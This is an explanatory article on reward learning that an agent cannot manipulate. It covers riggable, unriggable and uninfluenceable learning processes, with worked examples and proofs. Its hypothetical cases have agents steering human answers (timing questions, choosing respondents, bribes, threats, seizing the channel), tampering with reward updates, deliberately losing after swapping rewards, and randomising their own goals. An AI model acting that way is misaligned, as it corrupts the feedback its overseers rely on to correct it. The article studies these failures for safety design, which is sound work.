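# Reward learning that an agent cannot manipulate when it asks people about their values

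## Agents that learn their reward by asking people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines the reward by giving each complete course of events a number that measures how good it is. In the textbook case, a programmer writes this function before training starts. In reward learning, the agent learns it from people's answers to questions, their corrections, or their behaviour.

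When an agent learns its reward from people while acting, what they tell it depends partly on what it does. It may then collect more reward by steering them towards an easy goal than by finding out what they value. The theory is largely about which ways of learning prevent this, and how agents that learn in those ways behave.

### Why designers have the agent learn its reward

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, partly because the user understands the task only implicitly (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). People can recognise a well-run kitchen, for example, but few could write down a rule for scoring one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle that usually follows. The designer starts with a proxy, a simple reward function that seems broadly right. The agent finds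 some simple behaviour that scores well on the proxy but is nothing like what the user wanted. The user adds requirements, and the cycle repeats. If the agent learns its reward function with a person in the loop, that person can correct the function whenever the agent finds an exploit.

Designers could still separate learning from acting by having an expert demonstrate the task before the agent carries it out. One reason to mix them, given in an article on Arbital, a site of explanatory essays, is that people would like a system to query them when it is uncertain. A robot that finishes learning before it starts work cannot ask anyone about a case its training left out. Armstrong and colleagues therefore study an agent with "one life", which learns its reward function and earns its reward in the same run.

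An agent that learns its goal by asking people may be able to influence their answers. Suppose a designer tells an agent to look up the right goal on a list that nobody can alter. Reading the list can only inform the agent. But if the agent can also write on the list, the easiest way to score well under the same instruction may be to write down an easy goal and then meet it. A person who answers questions is closer to the writable list. In the discussion under the forum post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, one participant argues that a human's statement is not a fixed fact for the AI to discover, since the AI's own actions can rig it. A list that is read-only today may also become writable once the agent is more capable.

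An agent can influence what it learns about people's values without force or fraud. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent with a good model of the people it questions. It could choose whom to ask each question, wait until people are tired, phrase questions ambiguously, or pick hypothetical cases that it expects to draw the response it needs. His example is the trolley problem, in which people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases have much the same form. An agent that generalises from simple examples could ask about the version whose answer generalises in its favour. Armstrong lists bribes, threats and seizing the communication channel as the most extreme methods.

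### The formal setting

Armstrong and colleagues set the problem up with a small stock of symbols. On each turn the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. A history of length $m$ is the record so far,

$$h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m,$$

and every run lasts exactly $n$ turns, so $h_n$ is a complete history. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior $\xi$, its initial probability for each environment, and revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule as the history grows:

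$$P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi) \;\propto\; P(\mu \mid \xi)\,P(h_m \mid \mu).$$

An environment's new probability is its prior probability times the chance that it would have produced the observations so far, given the agent's actions, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the environments add up to 1.

An environment determines how each person would respond to each question in each situation. "The user answered 'doctor'" is therefore an observation, just like "the door is shut".

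A reward function $R$ assigns a real number to each complete history. A learning process $\rho$ is the rule $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$, which gives the probability of each candidate reward function for each complete history. Any reward learning procedure has to supply at least these probabilities, so the definition excludes very little. It also includes rules that people wouldn't ordinarily call learning, such as one that picks the reward function according to which lever the agent last pulled.

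The agent then looks for the policy with the highest value, where the value of $\pi$ after history $h_m$ is

$$V(h_m, \rho, \pi, \xi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

The outer sum runs over the ways the run could end, each weighted by its probability under the policy. The inner sum gives the reward for each ending according to the reward functions that the learning process yields there. So $V$, the policy's nominal value, is the expected reward under whichever reward function the agent finally learns. It can differ from the true value, which is the expected reward under the correct reward function.

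### Where the problem came from

Scoring actions by the values that the agent will end up with goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey worried that agents built to maximise reward would often work at cross-purposes to people, and proposed "value learners" instead: agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. (A utility function plays the same part here as a reward function.)

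Armstrong's 2015 paper gives a small example of what goes wrong when an agent scores its future conduct by its present values instead of its final ones. The agent is split evenly between two views of what is right, baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which view is correct. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. Its present values give each outcome half credit, so asking is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 1$. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, which at half credit are worth 1.5, so it never asks. Armstrong calls this the naïve "Cake or Death" problem. An agent that scores by its final values does ask, because it gives full credit to whatever it does after a clear answer, which makes asking worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$ against the same 1.5.

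But the repair works only while the agent is unsure what people will answer. Armstrong next supposes that the agent has worked out from earlier observations that people will say "cake". Asking would then certainly lead to one cake, worth 1. If the agent doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between cake and death, so it can cause three deaths at half credit each, for a total of 1.5. It therefore deliberately avoids asking, although in any normal sense it already knows the answer. If cake had been the easier option, the agent would have gone to some trouble to have someone confirm it. Armstrong called this behaviour "motivated value selection". His first proposed remedy borrows from ordinary probability, where someone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. By analogy, no action should change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct, a condition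 he called "conservation of expected ethics".

Dewey's design may already have had this fault. According to the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey noted that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one utility function so long as its probabilities over them are well behaved. The post's author accepts this but doubts that it holds in a straightforward implementation, because the updates come from humans whom the agent's actions might influence. The author suggests testing a design by asking whether the agent would gain expected utility from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. If it would, the design is at fault, even when the task is as harmless as flagging pictures of the digit nine.

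Armstrong and Leike brought the question to reinforcement learning in a 2016 workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) summarised the paper as a study of the incentives an agent has when it learns about its reward function while maximising reward, with some ways to weaken its incentive to manipulate the learning. The 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues grew out of this work and replaced the cake example with a gentler one.

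### A child asks its parents

A child is choosing between two careers and does not know which it ought to want. It can ask one parent, either its mother ($M$) or its father ($F$), who answers "banker" ($B$) or "doctor" ($D$). The run lasts one turn, so there are four complete histories: $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. The learning process gives probability 1 to the banker reward function $R_B$ after $MB$ or $FB$, and to the doctor reward function $R_D$ after $MD$ or $FD$. Banking is the easier career to succeed in. To keep the arithmetic short, Armstrong and colleagues set $R_B$ to 10 on every history and $R_D$ to 1.

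The four possible environments are $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, where the first subscript is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The example becomes useful when only the prior over these environments changes. The last two columns below show $V$ for each choice of parent.

| Prior | $\mu_{BB}$ | $\mu_{BD}$ | $\mu_{DB}$ | $\mu_{DD}$ | Ask mother | Ask father |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
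| $\xi_1$: the parents always agree | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| $\xi_2$: their answers are independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| $\xi_3$: mother says banker, father says doctor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Under $\xi_3$, the child knows in advance what each parent will say, so it picks its career by picking whom to ask. The learning process is then riggable, meaning that some choice of actions changes the expected reward function. Under $\xi_2$, the process is unriggable because the choice of parent doesn't change the probability of each career. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the choice of parent still decides the career. The process is also uninfluenceable only under $\xi_1$, where facts about the world already determine the career and asking either parent reveals it.

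The inner sum in $V$ assigns one number to each complete history, so it is an ordinary reward function. For the child, it is 10 when the history contains the word "banker" and 1 when it contains "doctor". An agent that maximises $V$ is in effect rewarded for hearing a particular word. How much harm this does depends on how much the agent's actions can affect which word it hears.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

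In an example this small, it is easy to see where the agent can manipulate what it learns. For larger designs, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams. In these graphs, square nodes represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards whose expected sum it maximises, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow into a circle or diamond represents causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it makes that decision.

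The agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. Influence travels only along the arrows, so the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

Drawn this way, the child's problem has a square for the choice of parent, one circle each for the parents' opinions, the answer, and the learned reward function, and a diamond for the reward. Arrows run from the choice to the answer, from the answer to the reward function, and from the reward function to the reward. Because the answer is on the path from the choice to the reward, the child may have a motive to influence it. No arrow runs from the choice to the parents' opinions, so the child has no motive to change their minds, at least in this one-turn model. If the child had time to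 argue with its mother first, an accurate diagram would need that arrow.

The method can show that a design does not give the agent a particular motive, but it cannot show that a design does. This is because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, and with the actual probabilities there may be no dependence. The child's diagram, for example, is the same under all three priors. Under $\xi_1$ the path is still present, but the child gains nothing by choosing between its parents, since both would give the same reply.

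Everitt and colleagues add a finer rule. If something affects reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. So if a person's answer matters to an agent only as evidence on which it will act, the agent has reason to seek a clear answer but not a convenient one. Several designs for safe reward learning try to make human answers matter only in this way. All these conclusions depend on the arrows in the diagram, which encode the modeller's assumptions about what can affect what.

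### Tampering with feedback and gaming a reward function

The child's behaviour differs from gaming a reward function, a more familiar failure that people often group it with. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game may circle endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. The program hasn't changed anyone's feedback or altered the scoring code. The designer wrote a rule that rewards the wrong thing, and can fix the problem by writing a better one.

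Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from reward tampering, in which the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The agent might corrupt the information that the reward function receives about the world or alter the reward function itself. Feedback tampering is of the second kind, because the agent changes which reward function is learned by influencing the human input it is learned from. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that keeps its reward at the maximum. In 2021 they judged that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, though they mentioned a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotional state to produce more "likes".

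Gaming and tampering call for different remedies, and the remedy for gaming can lead to tampering. Having a person correct a bad reward function creates a channel that the agent may be able to influence. In the child's case, improving $R_B$ and $R_D$ would not help, because the child would still go to its mother under $\xi_3$ even if each function perfectly measured success in its career.

It is less clear whether the child is tampering than the wireless case might suggest. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with its reward function when it influences that function by breaking one of the conditions under which the user expected the learned function to match the intended one. Those conditions are often implicit. If the designer assumed that the parents would agree, or that the child would not choose between them based on their likely answers, then a condition has failed. If the designer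 meant the child to be free to ask either parent, no condition has failed, even though the child's incentive is the same. Armstrong and colleagues don't need to settle what the user assumed, because they define their conditions only in terms of the learning process and the prior.

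## Learning that the agent's choices can steer

The child with two parents follows the same learning process under every prior, but it can pick its own career under one prior and cannot change its odds under another. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish such cases in general by comparing what an agent can expect to learn under different policies. If its expected reward function is the same whatever it does next, the agent cannot push its learning towards an easier goal.

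### The expected reward function

A reward function is in effect a list of numbers, one for each complete history, so averaging two reward functions means averaging the two lists entry by entry. If $R_1$ gives some history 4 and $R_2$ gives it 10, the half-and-half mixture gives it 7. Weighting each candidate by the probability that the learning process $\rho$ gives it after a complete history $h_n$ yields the expected reward function:

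$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

Now suppose the agent has reached some history $h_m$, with part of the run still to come. The learning process is unriggable for the prior $\xi$ if, for every such history, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If two policies give different sums after any history, the process is riggable.

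The condition has to hold after every history because an agent that can't steer the learning process at the start may be able to later. It is also relative to a prior, since the prior determines which answers the agent expects to hear. The sum averages reward functions, not rewards, so an agent with an unriggable process can still earn more under one policy than another, as any useful agent must. But its choice of policy can't change, on average, the reward function used to score it.

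### Why the expectation is a martingale

When the policy makes no difference to the sum, the expected reward function is also well defined partway through a run. Write it $e_\rho(h_m, \xi)$. Taking action $a$ now and then carrying on in any way at all is one more policy, so it must leave the expectation where it was:

$$e_\rho(h_m, \xi) = \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o, \xi).$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where each bet may win or lose but the average change is zero. Likewise, an agent with an unriggable process can choose its actions, but no choice shifts its beliefs about the reward on average.

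The condition is slightly weaker than Armstrong's 2015 "conservation of expected ethics" because it constrains only the average function, and different sets of probabilities can have the same average.

The forum post *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduced the 2020 paper, illustrates the condition with a coin. Someone tosses the coin where the agent can't see it, and the result determines which of two reward functions applies. If the agent doesn't look, it stays evenly split between the two. If it looks, it becomes certain of one or the other with equal probability, so its average belief is still evenly split. But if the learning process would count a coin turned to heads as the result, an agent that can turn the coin can move the average entirely to the heads function.

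An agent can start from a prior and update on evidence without satisfying the condition. In an example from the same post, someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. You may visit it in an hour, and you want to predict what it will show in two hours. You start at 50% for heads and update on what you last saw. This is a correct forecast of the coin, but you can turn the coin over during your visit, so an agent that took its goal from the forecast could choose its goal.

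A procedure that looks more careful can also fail, because it can give the AI a reason to stay uncertain. In the post's example, an AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It is told to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, to take that guard's answer as correct. Suppose that death is easier to maximise and that the AI is almost certain the red guard is truthful and will say "cake". Then it does best never to become quite sure. It can walk away, or use the delay to gain control of the guard and force the other answer. Asking one guard at random straight away is cruder, but the post counts it as proper learning. The AI may believe the liar, but it has still learned something about the world, even though it has attached the wrong goal to it.

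### Testing the definition on the child

Under $\xi_3$, where the parents are certain to disagree, the expected reward function is $R_B$ if the child asks its mother and $R_D$ if it asks its father. These differ, so the process is riggable.

Under $\xi_2$, where their answers are independent, asking either parent gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D,$$

and so does choosing a parent at random. The run lasts one turn, so the empty history is the only one at which the child has a choice, and the process is unriggable.

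In this example, the mother says "banker" with probability $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{BD})$ and the father with probability $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{DB})$, so the process is unriggable exactly when $P(\mu_{BD}) = P(\mu_{DB})$. A later forum post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, points out that this equality is fragile when the parents can disagree. For example, the child might find a parent's diary before asking anyone. If the diary is the mother's and shows that she favours banking, a child that began with $\xi_2$ is left with $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, each with probability 1/2. Asking her now leads to $R_B$ for certain, while asking the father leads to $R_B$ with probability 1/2. If the child could find the diary during the run, the process was riggable from the start, because the definition covers every history.

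New abilities can do the same damage as new information. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that grants a user access if they type the right password. The designers then let the bot message users to ask for the password. Although the password check hasn't changed, the bot can now also tell users the password, and it gets the most reward by telling everyone and letting them all in.

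This fragility makes the condition hard to meet for the agents that most need it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". To make a process unriggable, its designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process that is nearly unriggable, but easier to specify and change, could work.

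### Sacrificing reward with certainty

Steering is bad for the people whose wishes the agent avoids hearing. It can also make the agent do something worse by every standard it is considering.

In the paper, a policy $\pi'$ sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy $\pi$, from some history $h_m$ onwards, if every complete history that could follow under $\pi$ scores higher than every one that could follow under $\pi'$, according to all the candidate reward functions. A candidate is any function to which the learning process gives some probability after some complete history. So an agent that follows $\pi'$ gives up reward no matter how events turn out and no matter which candidate is correct.

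The child does this after one small change. Keep the prior $\xi_3$, and let asking the mother cost 1 under both reward functions.

| Action | Function the child learns | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | $R_B$ | 9 | 0 |
| Ask father | $R_D$ | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better for a future banker (10 against 9) and for a future doctor (1 against 0). But the child doesn't compare the two choices under the same reward function, because the parent it asks determines which function applies. It gets 9 under $R_B$ if it asks its mother and 1 under $R_D$ if it asks its father, so it asks its mother. It would still ask her as long as choosing her over the father lowered its reward under $R_B$ by less than 9.

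A commenter under *Why we want unbiased learning processes* built a messier case with the same structure. An agent can either ask a person about trying heroin or administer it without asking. If it administers the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that gives 5 for administering and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a reward function that gives −1 for administering and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent administers the drug because it would get 5 for doing so and only 1 for asking.

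The commenter objected that the agent knows how its own action will change its goal. They suggested that it should choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. This stops the sacrifice. A child that scores both options by an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ gets 4.5 from asking its mother and 5.5 from asking its father, so it asks its father. But scoring future conduct by present values also caused the failure in the naïve "Cake or Death" problem, where the agent had no reason to ask anyone. The reply in the thread also objected that the current estimate itself depends on what the agent has already done.

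### Why an unriggable learner never does this

According to Proposition 6 of the paper, if a learning process is unriggable, the policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy, $\pi^*$, sacrifices reward with certainty to some policy $\pi$. Then for each candidate $R$ there is a number $g(R)$ that lies above every score $\pi^*$ can get and below every score $\pi$ can get. A mixture of $R_1$ and $R_2$ with weights $q$ and $1-q$ also has such a number, $q\,g(R_1) + (1-q)\,g(R_2)$. So whichever candidate or mixture the agent ends up learning, $\pi$ scores above the number for it and $\pi^*$ scores below.

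The average height of the line depends only on the average reward function, which is the same for both policies in an unriggable process. The value of $\pi$ is therefore above this average height and the value of $\pi^*$ is below it, so $\pi^*$ wasn't the best policy after all.

The child example shows where the argument depends on unriggability. With the penalty for asking the mother, the lines can be set at 9.5 for $R_B$ and 0.5 for $R_D$. Under $\xi_2$, the average line is 5 whichever parent the child asks. Asking the father is worth 5.5 and asking the mother 4.5, so the child asks its father. Under $\xi_3$, however, the line is 9.5 if the child asks its mother and 0.5 if it asks its father. Asking the mother is worth 9, which is below its line, and asking the father is worth 1, which is above its line. But the lines are so far apart that asking the mother is still worth more, so the child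 asks her.

The words "with certainty" limit the proposition's guarantee. An unriggable learner may still choose a policy that scores lower on average than another policy under every candidate reward function, and *Why we want unbiased learning processes* argues that this is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which scores 0 under both of two equally likely functions, or find out which function is correct and pursue it, which scores 1 under the correct function and −2 under the other. Finding out averages $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$ under each function, so doing nothing scores higher under both. But the score under a function is −2 only when that function is the wrong one. The agent should find out which function is correct because it then always earns 1 under that function.

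### What relabelling the reward functions proves

In Theorem 7, Armstrong and colleagues prove the other half of the result, that every riggable learner would sacrifice reward if it had suitably different reward functions to learn. A riggable learner doesn't always sacrifice reward with the functions it has. For example, the original child, without the penalty, has a riggable process but sacrifices nothing, since $R_B$ is 10 and $R_D$ is 1 on every history.

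A relabelling $\sigma$ replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. For instance, after hearing "banker", the child learns $\sigma(R_B)$ instead of $R_B$. The relabelling must be affine, which means it preserves mixtures. For example, the half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes the half-and-half mixture of their replacements. The theorem is that a learning process is riggable if and only if, under some affine relabelling, its best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

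One direction follows from Proposition 6. An affine relabelling preserves averages, so an unriggable process stays unriggable under any such relabelling and therefore never sacrifices reward with certainty.

For the other direction, the proof starts with a riggable process and builds a relabelling that exposes the fault. It takes the latest point in the run at which the agent's next action still changes the expected reward function. Two actions there, $a$ and $a'$, lead to different expected reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The relabelling turns every candidate into a function that depends only on which of these two actions the agent took at that point, and that always gives $a'$ one point more than $a$. It turns $R_1$ into a function that gives 1 for $a$ and 2 for $a'$, and $R_2$ into one that gives −1 for $a$ and 0 for $a'$.

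An agent that takes $a$ is scored, on average, by the first of these functions and gets 1. An agent that takes $a'$ is scored by the second and gets 0. Any other action also gets 0. So the best policy takes $a$, even though every candidate gives one more point for $a'$ than for $a$. In the child's case under $\xi_3$, $a$ is asking the mother and $a'$ is asking the father. The pattern is the same as in the penalty example, with smaller numbers.

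This is a weak prediction about any particular system. The relabelled functions exist for the proof. Whatever the original candidates measured, the new ones ignore everything except a single choice, and nobody would want an agent to learn them. A riggable system won't necessarily throw reward away. Whether it does depends on the reward functions it is actually learning about, and on whether it loses anything by steering.

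The theorem is more useful to a designer when the learning rule has to be fixed before anyone knows what people will ask for. If the rule is riggable, the agent avoids this kind of self-defeating behaviour only by luck, and could show it under a different set of wishes. An unriggable rule guarantees that the agent avoids it for every set of wishes that an affine relabelling can produce.

An observer also cannot tell whether a learning process is riggable by watching what the agent does. A child built from the start to want to hear the word "banker" would go to its mother, as the original child does, but it learns nothing, so its process is unriggable. The two children differ only in how their behaviour relates to the candidates the agent was meant to be learning about. The paper therefore studies the learning process and leaves aside whether the agent's behaviour is flawed.

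### Chess with a swapped reward

Even an unriggable process can leave the agent a lot of room for manipulation. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. On heads it plays white, and its reward function $R_{\text{white}}$ gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black, and its reward function is $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. If it does this and the coin lands heads, it plays white but is rewarded when white fails to win.

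The process is unriggable because the expected reward function is an even mixture whether or not the agent makes the swap. The agent gets $R_{\text{white}}$ with probability 1/2 in both cases, on heads without the swap and on tails with it. But it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one, so the agent makes the swap and then loses, which is the opposite of what the designer intended.

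The definition misses this because it averages the reward functions separately from everything else in the history. The swap leaves each function as likely as before and changes only which function goes with which side. The value $V$ depends on that pairing because it scores each history by the function the agent learns in that history. Proposition 6 doesn't help either, because the two functions always add up to 1, so no policy can be worse than another under both.

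### Settling the reward by a coin toss

An agent can also exploit an unriggable process by pretending to learn. The forum post *uninfluenceable agents* describes agents that randomise their own preferences as a form of artificial learning when the real process is slow or incomplete.

Suppose a household robot has three days to work. At the end of the first day, its owner will decide whether it should cook or tidy, and is equally likely to choose either. A day's work on a task earns 1 under the matching reward function and 0 under the other, and no work on the first day would be useful under both. If the robot waits for the decision, it has two days left and earns 2. Now suppose the learning process would also accept the result of a coin that the robot tosses on the first morning. The toss makes each reward function certain half the time, so the average probability of each is still one half,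 and the process is still unriggable. The robot then works for three days on whichever task came up and earns a nominal 3. That task matches the owner's actual choice only half the time, so the true value of the robot's work is 1.5 on average.

The robot benefits from being certain about its goal, whatever the source of the certainty, because it can then put all its effort into one task. Flipping a coin brings this benefit just as learning what its owner wants does, and an unriggable process gives the robot no reason to prefer learning. Unriggability restricts only the odds of each goal. If the owner were 70% likely to choose cooking, a fair coin would change the expected reward function and make the process riggable, but a device that came up "cook" 70% of the time would keep it unriggable.

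Ruling out the swap and the coin requires a stronger condition: facts about the world must determine the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this condition is nearly equivalent to the weaker one when the set of possible environments is large enough.

### Repairing a riggable process by algebra

Unriggability is a condition on averages, so a designer can impose it by arithmetic, as Appendix B of the paper shows. The designer picks a default policy, a fixed way of acting that nobody has optimised for reward. The starting average is the reward function that the agent would be expected to learn by following this policy. The method then corrects every action to keep that average unchanged.

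The correction for taking action $a$ after history $h_m$ is

$$T(h_m a) = e_{\rho_m}(h_m, \pi, \xi) - \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o, \pi, \xi),$$

where $\pi$ is the default policy and $\rho_m$ is the process as corrected up to turn $m$. The first term is the expected reward function before the action. The second is what the expectation would become after the action, with the agent following the default from then on. Their difference is itself a reward function, and the method adds it to whatever the agent would have learned on any history that passes through that action. Working forward from the first turn to the last, this cancels every shift in the average that an action would have caused.

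The paper's small example has one turn, two actions and two equally likely observations. Action $a$ always leads to the function $R$. Action $a'$ leads to $R$ after observation $o$ and to $R'$ after observation $o'$. The default is $a$, so the average to conserve is $R$. Taking $a'$ would have moved it to $\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}R'$, and the correction is

$$R - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}R'\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}R'.$$

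Adding this to both outcomes of $a'$ gives:

| History | Learned before the repair | Learned after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $o$ or $o'$ | $R$ | $R$ |
| $a'$, then $o$ | $R$ | $\tfrac{3}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}R'$ |
| $a'$, then $o'$ | $R'$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}R'$ |

The two outcomes of $a'$ now average to $R$, as they should. The child who has read its mother's diary is in the same situation, with asking the mother as the default. Asking her leads to $R_B$ for certain, while asking the father is equally likely to produce either answer. With the original rewards of 10 and 1, the repaired child scores $15 - 0.5 = 14.5$ if its father says "banker" and $5 + 0.5 = 5.5$ if he says "doctor". The average is 10, the same as it gets from asking its mother, so it no longer gains by choosing which parent to ask.

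The average of the outcomes has to be pure $R$, but one outcome still contains some $R'$. The other outcome therefore needs a negative weight on $R'$ and a weight above 1 on $R$. Its weights still add up to 1, but it isn't a compromise between the candidates, because a compromise would give neither a negative weight.

The repair gives the right averages, but it can also give the agent strange goals that nobody stated. Let $R$ count tidy rooms and $R'$ count cooked meals. After $a'$ and $o$, the agent loses half a point for every cooked meal, so it has a reason to throw dinners away, although neither candidate function rewarded that. After $a'$ and $o'$, the original process would have had the agent cook, but the repaired agent gives equal weight to meals and rooms.

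The correction also doesn't prevent manipulation that leaves the averages unchanged. In the chess example, the correction for the swap is zero, so the corrected agent still swaps its reward and loses on purpose.

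## Learning a reward fixed by the world

The chess player that swaps its reward and the robot that tosses a coin both exploit the fact that a single world can leave the agent with different reward functions, depending on what it does. When the chess coin lands heads, for instance, the agent plays for a white win if it left the functions alone and against a white win if it swapped them. Armstrong and colleagues prevent this with a stronger condition, under which the reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal the function but can't change it.

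### A rule from environments to reward functions

The condition uses a second rule, written $\eta$, which gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ in each environment $\mu$. The agent can't observe $\mu$ directly, but it can work out from its history how probable each environment is and average over them:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \eta, \xi) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

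A learning process $\rho$ is uninfluenceable for the prior $\xi$ if some $\eta$ gives the same probabilities as $\rho$ for every reward function after every complete history. The agent's actions affect the probabilities that $\eta$ gives only through $P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$, the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in.

The child passes this test under $\xi_1$, where its parents always agree. Let $\eta$ assign the banker function $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and the doctor function $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$. Hearing "banker" from either parent rules out $\mu_{DD}$, so the formula gives $R_B$ probability 1, as the child's own learning process does. Similarly, both give $R_D$ probability 1 after the child hears "doctor".

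Under $\xi_2$, where the parents answer independently, no such rule exists. Suppose there were one.

- After the mother says "banker", $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_B$. The average of $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BB})$ and $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD})$ must therefore be 1. Since neither can exceed 1, both equal 1.
- After the father says "doctor", $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_D$. By the same reasoning, $P(R_D \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$.

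So $\eta$ would have to assign both careers probability 1 in $\mu_{BD}$, which is impossible. A designer could resolve this by counting the mother's answer even when the child asks the father, which is the idea behind counterfactual learning.

The coin-tossing robot fails for the same reason. In a world where the owner would say "cook" and the coin would land on "tidy", the reward function the robot learns depends on whether it waits for the owner or tosses the coin. The forum post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* compares two agents in a similar case. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns only from the human's confirmation, but not if it also learns from its own randomising.

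### Why an uninfluenceable process is unriggable

The proof takes two lines. Start from any history $h_m$, let the agent follow any policy $\pi$, and write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over all the ways the run could then end. The probability that the agent can expect to give $R$ at the end is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\big] = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)\big]$$

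$$= \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The first line substitutes the definition of $\eta$ and moves the average inside the sum. The second uses the fact that the average of a Bayesian's future probability for $\mu$ equals their present probability, however they plan to gather evidence. The final expression doesn't depend on the policy, so no choice of actions can shift the expected reward function.

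The argument holds the expected probability of every single candidate fixed, so an uninfluenceable process also meets Armstrong's stricter condition of 2015.

### Theorem 4 and the way back

The converse is false as it stands, since the child under $\xi_2$ is unriggable but influenceable. Theorem 4 of the paper gives a partial converse. For any process $\rho$ that is unriggable for a prior $\xi$, there is another process $\rho'$, with its own set of environments and its own prior $\xi'$, such that:

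- $\xi'$ predicts the same observations as $\xi$ after every history and action;
- $\rho'$ has the same expected reward function as $\rho$ after every complete history;
- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi'$.

The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, those that fix one reply to every possible sequence of actions.

This works because there are usually many more deterministic environments than histories. With two actions, two observations and two turns, there are 16 complete histories and 64 deterministic environments. The designer of $\eta$ can choose a reward function for each of the 64 environments but only has to match 16 averages.

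The proof builds $\eta$ by taking the average reward function before the run and adding the shift that each reply in the environment would cause if the agent heard it. For the child under $\xi_2$, the starting average is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent would shift it by $\tfrac12 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, and hearing "doctor" from either would shift it by $\tfrac12 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$. In $\mu_{BB}$ both shifts are towards banking, and in $\mu_{BD}$ they cancel. The table gives the resulting functions next to a second solution from the same paper.

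| Environment | Function from the construction | A second solution |
|---|---|---|
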